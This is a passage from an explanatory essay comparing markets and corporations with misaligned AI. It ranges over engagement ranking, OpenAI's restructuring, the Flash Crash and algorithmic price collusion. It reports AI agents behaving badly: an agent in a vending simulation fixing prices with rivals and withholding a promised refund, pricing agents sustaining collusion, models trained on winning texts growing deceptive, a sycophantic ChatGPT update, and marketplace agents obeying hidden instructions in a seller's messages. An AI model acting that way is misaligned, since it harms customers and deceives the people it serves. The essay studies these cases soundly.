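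A company can profit from such a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product. According to the brief, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X blocks full threads. Such a company can grow just as fast as one that wins the same number of customers by improving its product, so competitive selection rewards both strategies.

### What people click on and what they say they want

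Once people are on the app, many social media companies rank the posts they see by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will reply, share or linger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with users' own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see more like it.

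Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the date-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically vary.) But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the date-ordered feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also found the writers of the algorithm's political tweets much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading those tweets left them feeling worse about their political opponents.

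The differences in what users wanted are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks posts than when posts appear in date order. If users hardly prefer what the algorithm shows them, the extra time is poor evidence that the company is serving them better.

Ranking by what users say they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each user rated highest, the selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The result may not hold for a real feed, since the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. Still, a feed could give each user what they ask for and collectively leave users with a politics that few of them want.

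### Repair, and how long it takes

Economists' standard reply to most of this is that governments can repair market failures. If the dye works has to pay a $150 tax on each batch that dirties the river, it will cancel a batch that earns $100. It will still make a batch that earns $200, and it should, because the gain is larger than the harm. A tax set to match the harm to outsiders is called a Pigouvian tax. A court can create the same incentive by making the dye works compensate the laundry. Governments can also break up monopolies, require sellers to disclose faults and redistribute income. In the bread economy, moving $40 from the richer person to the poorer one gives them 50 loaves each, with no other change to the market.

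Leaded petrol is a case where regulation corrected a market failure. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and some workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. The additive made drivers' engines run more smoothly, but everyone nearby breathed the lead. The federal government first issued rules to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973, and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

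So the United States took 50 years to start removing lead from petrol and 73 to finish. The delay did enormous harm, but the problem did not change in the meantime, and a limit on lead written in 1973 still made sense for the petrol of 1990. A rule about an AI system's behaviour may become outdated much sooner if developers replace the system every few months.

Governments are responding faster to social media. By early 2026, 34 American states had restricted phones in schools, and Australia had barred children under 16 from holding accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results could justify a tax on use, but the right rate is hard to find, because each user who leaves makes the app less useful to those who stay and makes non-users feel less left out. Businesses may also find ways to profit from helping people use social media less. Some of these economists have founded a company,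 Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, though they acknowledge that they don't know whether it will be widely adopted.

### A gap or a different target

Saying that markets are "not aligned with human preferences" could mean that they respond to what people want, but imperfectly. Examples include the polluted river, the overpriced medicine, the unsold cars, and TikTok for the students who would pay to be rid of it. In each case people would pay for a better outcome, and the amount they would pay roughly measures the gap between what they want and what they get. A tax or a rule can narrow that gap, and the market still responds to what people will pay for.

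Or it could mean that markets follow spending, which overlaps with what people want only under some conditions. Even if a government corrected every error in the bread economy, the person with no money would still get no bread. This argument doesn't require treating corporations as agents with their own goals, because the two-person economy has no corporations.

When sellers shape what people want, it is hard to say whether markets are giving people what they want. People can come to want whatever firms find profitable to supply, instead of firms adapting to what people already wanted.

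The premise seems true of present markets mainly in the weaker sense. Wealth gives some people far more weight than others, but the money belongs to people, directly or through the firms and governments that act for them, so markets still respond to human wants. The premise would be true in the stronger sense only if much of the spending stopped reflecting what any person wants. The theorem allows for this because its proof applies to any buyer with an income and consistent preferences, human or not.

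## How far corporations resemble misaligned AI

Several writers compare corporations to AI systems with bad goals. If the comparison is sound, the history of corporations is evidence about what happens when something powerful pursues a goal people do not share, and about what limits the damage.

Thomas Hobbes compared the state to a machine in *Leviathan* (1651), calling it "an artificial man" and likening it to automata that move by springs and wheels, as a watch does. In *The Handover*, the political scientist David Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to companies. He argues that modern states and corporations resemble robots because people can copy the same design from country to country and it works with whoever is there. He credits them with much of the modern rise in wealth and life expectancy, and blames them for world wars and colonial exploitation.

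The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Ted Chiang (2017), also a science fiction writer, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang thought that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thought that corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using their own insight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the NZ Herald, describes the fossil fuel industry as a machine with human components and a fixed objective of maximising profit, and says that "it has won".

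These writers see four similarities between corporations and misaligned AI. A corporation has a narrow goal that accountants can measure, and it can do things that none of its members could do alone. It keeps operating when members leave, and it can influence the officials who regulate it.

Chiang concludes that fears of superintelligent AI are really the technology industry's picture of itself. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that a resemblance between corporations and misaligned AI can't show this. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't prove they will never exist. If corporations do cause harm by pursuing a narrow goal, that is, if anything, a reason to worry about AI. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths, but also a great force for good.

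### Whether companies have one goal

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains that a fixed goal is dangerous in a machine because people cannot specify everything they care about, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out to achieve the goal they did specify. A company would be dangerous in the same way only if profit were its fixed goal.

The best-known legal support for that view is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a surplus of more than $100 million. He wanted to cut the price of his cars, expand production and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered Ford to pay them about $19 million. But the court refused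 to stop the expansion, because the judges said they were not business experts. American courts still usually defer to directors, who can defend most acts of generosity as good for profits in the long run. Ford lost on the dividend partly because he had testified to other motives.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court sided with a family that owned a chain of craft shops and objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. The majority wrote that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else, and that many don't. This remark is not a general rule, because the states make most American company law. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the two controlling owners of Craigslist, a website of mostly free advertisements, had adopted against eBay, a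 minority shareholder. The owners wanted to protect the site's public-spirited culture, but the judge did not accept this as a sufficient reason.

The law therefore leaves companies a good deal of freedom to pursue aims other than profit, as long as the owners agree. A family can agree on a religious purpose, as Hobby Lobby's owners did, but thousands of investors are unlikely to agree on any aim except profit. A company with dispersed owners therefore probably resembles a misaligned AI more closely than Hobby Lobby does.

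But dispersed owners have trouble controlling their managers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found evidence of this in 2003 by studying American states that had made hostile takeovers harder. Managers protected by these laws paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. These managers seem to have wanted a quiet life, which is a different failing from single-minded pursuit of profit.

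Stross makes the more modest claim that all companies need revenue as mammals need to breathe, while granting that a company also has other aims, including those of whoever runs it. But needing to breathe does not make an animal maximise its intake of air, and a company with some slack can pursue its other aims.

Chiang asks why Facebook has no paid version without advertisements, and answers that its goal is to show people advertisements. An economist's reply, *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Digitopoly, 2017), argues that users probably would not pay more than Facebook earns from advertising to them. On this account, the company would drop advertisements if something else made more money. Facebook did start selling an ad-free version in Europe in 2023, under pressure from privacy regulators. The reply shows that Facebook does not pursue advertising for its own sake, but it does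 not dispute that the company pursues profit.

### OpenAI and the need for capital

OpenAI is a useful test of whether needing money changes an organisation's aims, because its founders tried to prevent that. They set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that it could develop AI for everyone's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI says donors eventually gave about $130 million.

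In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The non-profit's control faced its hardest test in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors' duty was to the mission, not to investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, because they had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman may also have mattered.

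In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI said it now needed more capital than investors would provide without ordinary shares. The investors had some leverage because a funding round of up to $40 billion, announced the following March, could shrink to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

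Former employees, law professors and others argued in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), that OpenAI was removing safeguards its founders had designed to keep the profit motive from overriding its mission. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing company, had already sued OpenAI over its shift toward profit. OpenAI responded by publishing old emails in which he had agreed that it needed billions of dollars a year.

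OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When it completed the change that October, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The change also removed the caps on profit. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

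Both changes of legal form followed a need for capital, and both gave investors better terms. That fits Stross's claim about revenue fairly well. It also fits the critics' account, since the company twice loosened a limit that its founders had adopted for this situation. But OpenAI needed billions only because its leaders wanted to build the most advanced systems themselves. A laboratory content to study other people's models could have funded itself with donations. The company also stopped short of what its investors would have accepted, because two public officials had the power to object. We can't tell from a single organisation whether capital changed the leaders' aims or only gave them a reason for something they already wanted. Still, the case shows that a legal duty to a mission offers limited protection when the staff and the investors both want something else.

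### Ability, persistence and influence

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* tests the claim about ability by looking at different kinds of task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because engineers can divide an airliner into parts and work on them at the same time. Strategy is harder to divide, so a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a strong player of the board game Go in 2010, but its team would probably not have played much better than that one person. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd that voted on its moves over the internet.

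A simple calculation shows why having more employees does little to improve a corporation's ideas. Suppose each employee proposes a plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the proposals are independent, the best of two averages about 106, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 132. The last 900 employees add only seven points. The calculation also overstates the gain, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers do not always recognise the best plan.

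AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations qualify as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

The claim about persistence is weaker than it looks. Companies replace their staff, and even chief executives, as a body replaces its cells, but Stross himself reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. This does not mean that most of them fail, because a company can also leave the index when another one buys it. An organisation that outlives its members also may not keep its aims, as OpenAI's history suggests.

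The evidence for influence over regulators is better. Stross describes two ways regulation fails, capture and delay. As an example of capture, he points out that in 2017 the head of the American communications regulator, who was then removing rules on internet providers, was a former lawyer for Verizon, one of the largest providers. Governments recruit from the industry because few other people understand it. As an example of delay, European rules on website cookies appeared in 2011, about fifteen years after they would have been most useful, and by then websites had other ways to track people. But Stross also credits regulation with making cars much safer, through features such as seat belts and crumple zones.

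Chiang claimed that Google, Facebook and Amazon avoid antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. Digitopoly replied that they face a great deal of scrutiny and that it restrains them. An American court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but the following year the judge declined to make it sell its web browser. So regulators do act against these companies, but slowly, and the companies can keep most of what they have gained in the meantime.

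### The people inside

Arbital's main objection to the comparison is that a company consists of people with interests of their own. Even a tobacco company's staff would balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. Executives may pass up a profitable crime because they could go to prison for it, while most of the gain would go to shareholders. A company also has no speed advantage over its rivals, its customers or the government, since people run all of them.

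The tobacco industry shows that staff can restrain a company, but that this can take decades. In the 1990s a paralegal copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents from its lawyers, and the company's former head of research spoke publicly about what it knew. Those disclosures helped the lawsuits that led to a 1998 settlement, in which the largest companies agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion. But in the early 1950s scientists had already published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and thousands of people went on working for the industry for more than forty years afterward.

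Employees will almost certainly refuse to help destroy themselves, but they are much less likely to refuse when the victims are strangers and the harm is gradual. Slate Star Codex similarly argues that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but that the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. A corporation is therefore a poor model for an AI system that kills everyone, but a reasonable one for a system that steadily harms outsiders.

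Staff can also restrain leaders who are trying to keep a company to its mission. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the directors whose job was to put the mission before profit by threatening to leave. A board with a fully automated workforce would not have faced that threat.

### When AI replaces the staff

Runciman writes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this. Real companies are poor profit-maximisers in large part because of the people in them, such as managers who want a quiet life, executives who fear prison, and employees who talk to journalists. If AI systems do these jobs and follow instructions, a company may pursue its owners' goal more single-mindedly than any company does now, and so resemble a misaligned AI more closely.

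AI systems that replace employees could still refuse to commit fraud. A fraud can fail because one employee in a thousand objects, whereas a thousand copies of one model will probably all agree or all refuse. A model trained to refuse fraud may even do so more reliably than a person, since it doesn't need a salary. But the company can then look for another supplier. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional account written as if from 2041, describes such a market. The main suppliers stop serving firms that break the law, and small companies sell less scrupulous systems for the jobs that need them. When the authorities catch a client, the supplier goes bankrupt, but the business was still a good bet for its owners.

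The limits on speed and ability would weaken too. An automated company could change its prices or contracts many times while an official reads one complaint. Its plans would no longer be limited to those its managers can think of or understand. Regulators could also use AI, as Estonia does in the story, but most governments in the story adopt it more slowly than the firms they oversee. According to Blake Smith's review of Runciman's book, Runciman expects states and corporations to be the best means of restraining AI. That seems plausible for states if they can keep up with the firms.

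Courts could still fine an automated company or close it down, but they would have nobody to send to prison. Suppose a fraud would earn $10 million and carries a 20 per cent chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a system that counts only money would commit the fraud, while a manager facing a 20 per cent chance of prison might well not. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the system, and a company with assets worth much less than that could not pay it.

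In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the sociologist Jerry Davis (2026) predicts that companies with no employees are coming soon. He draws on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm in control of a company could in effect exercise the company's legal rights, such as owning property, making contracts and spending money on political campaigns. American states compete to register companies, and LoPucki doubts that any government could regulate algorithmic control, because a company can easily move its registration elsewhere.

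Davis replies that governments could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and allow only humans in either role. In the fictional account, most countries still require human directors in 2041, but many of those directors leave much or all of the work to AI. Requiring human directors would therefore do little by itself. Making them personally responsible for the company's crimes would at least give them a reason to find out what it was doing.

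## What automated systems have done in competitive markets

Firms have let programs set prices and trade shares against one another for many years, and more recently researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets. These systems differ most in how much they learn. Programs that follow fixed rules go wrong mainly because of how their rules interact with those of other programs. A program that learns can find a strategy that nobody gave it, and a developer that trains a model on whatever wins can change how the model behaves in every setting, not only in the market.

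### Two repricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, above $23 million. A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory had looked for a copy on Amazon and found 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones at more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the page for days and worked out the rule behind each price.

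Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. By this rule, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million when Eisen's colleague first saw the page, and ten more rounds multiplied that by 10.8 to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the climb to that peak would take about 51 rounds.

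Each rule makes sense on its own. The first seller presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that the second had no copy and planned to buy its rival's if anyone placed an order. Whether the price spirals upward depends only on whether the product of the two multipliers is above one. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25 per cent, the product would have been 0.953, and the same two programs would have driven the price towards zero.

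Neither seller chose a price of $23 million, and for weeks neither seems to have checked it. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program then lowered its own to $134.97. The episode is a small example of a market moving as if it had a goal that no participant has. It was not a robust agent-agnostic process in Critch's sense, because a change to one program ended it within a day. Competitive selection also played little part. Buyers could get a used copy for under $40, so the sellers made no sales at these prices and other sellers had no reason to copy their pricing rules.

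### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the official explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

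News about European government debt had already unsettled the market when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

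The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold contracts for long. They soon tried to resell the contracts and, with few other buyers, sold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. All of this counted as trading, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. If traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the rule leads the program to sell 900 more in the next, even if no new buyer has appeared.

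At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their prices steadied when trading resumed and then recovered, but the trouble in individual shares was just starting. Many trading firms had designed their programs to pause after extreme price moves, which was prudent for each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. Some firms had a duty to quote prices at all times and met it with token quotes far from any realistic value, so a few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

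The fastest programs worked as usual during the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines records of every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classes 16 of those accounts as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounted for 34 per cent of trading volume, and their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts. During the crash they kept to the same limit, and the relation between their purchases and price movements did not change. Trading this way, they could not absorb an order for 75,000 contracts.

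This finding is more relevant to competitive selection than the crash itself. Kirilenko and colleagues note that firms with no formal duty to keep trading increasingly act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers. On the ordinary days, prices tended to rise just after the high-frequency accounts bought, which is consistent with a theory that such traders profit by reacting faster than other firms. If so, speed was profitable every day, and no one required firms to be willing to buy in a panic as a condition of taking part.

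Fortune (2016) reports that many people criticised the official explanation and that the exchange contested it. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a later court order against Sarao, a trader in Britain who admitted using a program to move prices by placing huge sell orders he did not intend to carry out. On the day of the crash, the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times, and they made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all the sell orders waiting in the market. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall, so they may have weakened the market but cannot have been the whole cause. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had written in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

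The mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against losses, the trading firms wanted quick profits at low risk, and Sarao wanted price swings that he could exploit. None of them needed or seems to have wanted a collapse. The crash is therefore a better example than the fly book of a bad result with no bad goal behind it, since repairing one firm's program might not have prevented it. It also shows how well people can respond. A safeguard designed in advance interrupted the fall in the contracts, and on 10 June the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500 that moves 10 per cent within five minutes. It helped the regulators that the harm was sudden, visible in the prices, and fell on the traders themselves. They would not have these advantages if the harm were slow and fell on outsiders.

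### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. Every period, each program chose one of 15 prices based only on what both sellers had charged in the previous period. The programs started with no information about how demand worked and had no way to communicate.

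The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future profit from charging price *a* after the pair of prices *s*. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 cells. After each period, the program revised one of them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit just earned, s′ is the latest pair of prices, and the last term is the highest estimate in the table for the next choice of price. The learning rate α sets how much the new experience counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, a cell holds 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the highest estimate for the next choice is 5.2. The cell then becomes 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The programs began by picking prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price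 had the highest estimate.

This formula contains no reference to rivals, but the programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. The economists measured profits on a scale from 0, for ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, for two sellers acting as a single monopoly. The programs reached between 70 and 90 per cent. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, 85 per cent on this scale is a profit of $185.

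The programs sustained these prices by punishing price cuts. If one program undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the earlier level, which made the cut unprofitable. The economists then removed the conditions that make punishment useful, to check that the high prices were not simply the result of poor learning. Programs with no memory of past prices competed almost normally. Programs with a δ of 0.35, which gave little weight to future profits, scored 16 per cent, and the coarse steps between the 15 prices could account for most of that. With four sellers instead of two, the score was still 56 per cent.

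The main practical doubt is how long the programs take to learn. At typical settings they needed 850,000 periods on average to reach stable behaviour. If each period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, though the programs began to raise prices much earlier. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the score fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

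Other economists have found that the result depends on the design of the program. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that give no weight to future profits. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while those that also worked out what they would have earned at other prices ended up competing. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the Q-learning program in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and concluded that it gave no immediate reason for alarm. So learning programs can reach high prices without anyone instructing them to, but it would be wrong to say that they generally do.

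German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in about 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often or respond faster to rivals. Profit margins at these stations rose by about 9 per cent on average, but not at those with no local competitor. In local markets with only two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

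The software did not help isolated stations, which should also have benefited if it only improved predictions of demand. This suggests that it weakened competition. Margins also took about a year to start rising, which fits with the programs having to learn. The evidence is indirect, because the economists inferred which stations had the software and could not see how it worked.

In both cases people chose the goal, which was profit, but the public would reject the result. This supports the first reading of "goals that humans did not choose", in which an owner picks something that people together would not. Nobody specified the strategy of punishing price cuts, but it was profitable, so the owners have no reason to stop it. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so regulators have little basis to act. Calvano and colleagues see one new opportunity for regulators, who could demand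 a firm's program and test it in a copy of its market, which they could not do with a human sales manager.

These results complicate the argument about competitive pressure, because the programs harmed customers by competing too little. Sellers who undercut each other are in a multipolar trap that benefits their customers, and these programs escaped it. Their escape weakens the assumption that automated competitors must always make each other worse off, since the same ability to punish and forgive could also sustain restraint that people want.

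### Language models as sellers and buyers

Language models can reach high prices with far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used a market much like Calvano's but replaced the tables with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent received the recent prices and profits and notes it had written earlier, then set a new price. The model did not change during a run. The economists told the agents to make long-run profit their top priority and did not mention collusion.

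Prices settled above the competitive level under both instructions the economists tried. They were higher when the economists warned the agents against undermining profitability than when they told them that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without expecting it to matter. The economists also analysed the agents' written output and found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

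This makes Calvano's figures somewhat less reassuring. Pairs of Q-learning programs have to learn to coordinate from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about price wars, and two rival shops may well rent the same model. However, the economists gave the model the goal of making a profit, so the experiment did not test whether a model would come to pursue profit unprompted.

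Buyers will use agents too, and the businesses those agents buy from will grow. Microsoft researchers built a simulation, Magentic Marketplace (2025), in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. When the search system showed them suitable businesses, the best models got customers close to the best possible deals. But the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, and the researchers estimated that answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Dishonest sellers could also manipulate some models. A few models sent all their payments to a seller that had hidden instructions in its messages.

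The customers in this simulation wanted good service at a good price, and their agents had instructions to get it. No one chose to reward speed, but the agents favored businesses that replied quickly. If real businesses faced such buyers, a restaurant would gain more from a faster reply than from better food, and restaurants that understood this would grow. The economy would then develop as if speed were its goal, even though every agent appeared to be doing its job. The experiment shows only the agents' bias, since its businesses did not grow or close as a result of their sales. The researchers could see the bias because they knew which business was best for each customer. A developer with the same information could correct its buying agents, for example by making them wait and compare offers.

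Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business tasks, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents each operate a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and they can email and trade with each other. In February 2026 the company reported that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, proposed to its competitors that they all charge the same prices. They accepted, and the agent noted that its plan had worked. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself, and sold goods at a large markup to a rival that was short of stock. In the version of the test without competitors, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money.

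The agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this is again mostly a case of someone choosing a narrow goal. The model's reasoning also suggested that it recognised the business as a simulation, and it may not treat real customers the same way. Nobody lost money, and employees of Andon Labs could read the messages in which the agent planned its conduct. An owner who gave a real agent the same instruction might look only at the balance, where an unsent refund would look like better performance.

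The agent fixed prices with rivals when that was profitable, and exploited them when it could make more money that way. An instruction to care only about the balance gives an agent no other reason to choose between cooperating with rivals and exploiting them.

### Models trained on what wins

In the experiments described so far, winning did not change the models, because the developers had already finished training them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models further based on which texts won. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played different audience members and chose between the texts. El and Zou then trained the two models to produce more texts like the ones the audience preferred, and in one variant also trained them on the audience's comments.

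The training improved the models' results but made their texts less honest, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful throughout. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist language. A 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

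A small advantage for deception is enough to produce a rise like the one in sales. If one pitch in ten is misleading, and misleading pitches succeed 58 per cent of the time while honest ones succeed 50 per cent of the time, then 5.8 misleading pitches and 45 honest ones succeed out of every 100. A model that learns to imitate the successful pitches will then mislead in 11.4 per cent of its own, a relative increase of 14 per cent. This increase corresponds to the covariance term of the Price equation, applied to texts in a training run instead of firms.

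This case comes closer than the other simulations to showing behaviour that spreads because it wins, even though nobody asked for it. El and Zou chose sales and votes as the measure of success, but they also asked the models to be honest, and the training partly overrode that request. It is less clear whether the models acquired a new goal. They may have learned only that a certain style of text succeeds, and that habit could fade if the measure changed.

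The results also call for caution because the simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it, complain or warn their friends. This removes the main check on deception in markets. A language model also counted the deceptive texts. The percentages are relative, so a rise of 188.6 per cent means that disinformation nearly tripled but does not show how common it became. The models were much smaller than those that large companies sell. The experiment shows that training on approval can reward dishonesty, but the size of the effect could be very different with real people.

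OpenAI did something similar with real users, though not as an experiment about honesty. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's answers. It thought that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. The update had scored well on standard tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly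 off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the favourable results and released the update.

This case is better evidence than any simulation that a system can acquire a tendency nobody gave it and keep that tendency through selection because it scores well. OpenAI wanted to please its users but did not set out to flatter them. However, the selection happened inside one company, and OpenAI describes a mistake in training and testing. Rivalry with other AI companies may have encouraged it to rely on users' approval or to release the update quickly, but OpenAI's account does not establish that.

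The episode also shows how fast domestication can work, since OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT within days. Bad publicity gave the company a reason to act, and the flattery was so crude that ordinary users recognised it. A model that flattered people a little less obviously might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

Customers do not always push companies to correct their models, either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it to paying subscribers within days. The restored version did not include the April update, and these users may have been right that it suited them better. But OpenAI could not tell from their willingness to pay whether the model had been good for them or only pleasant to talk to, and neither could a competitor deciding what to copy.

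## An economy in which machines trade with machines

The automated traders described so far all worked for a person or a firm, and most of what they sold was for people to use. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagined an economy with no human owners or consumers.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology improves people's lives, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money for something else.

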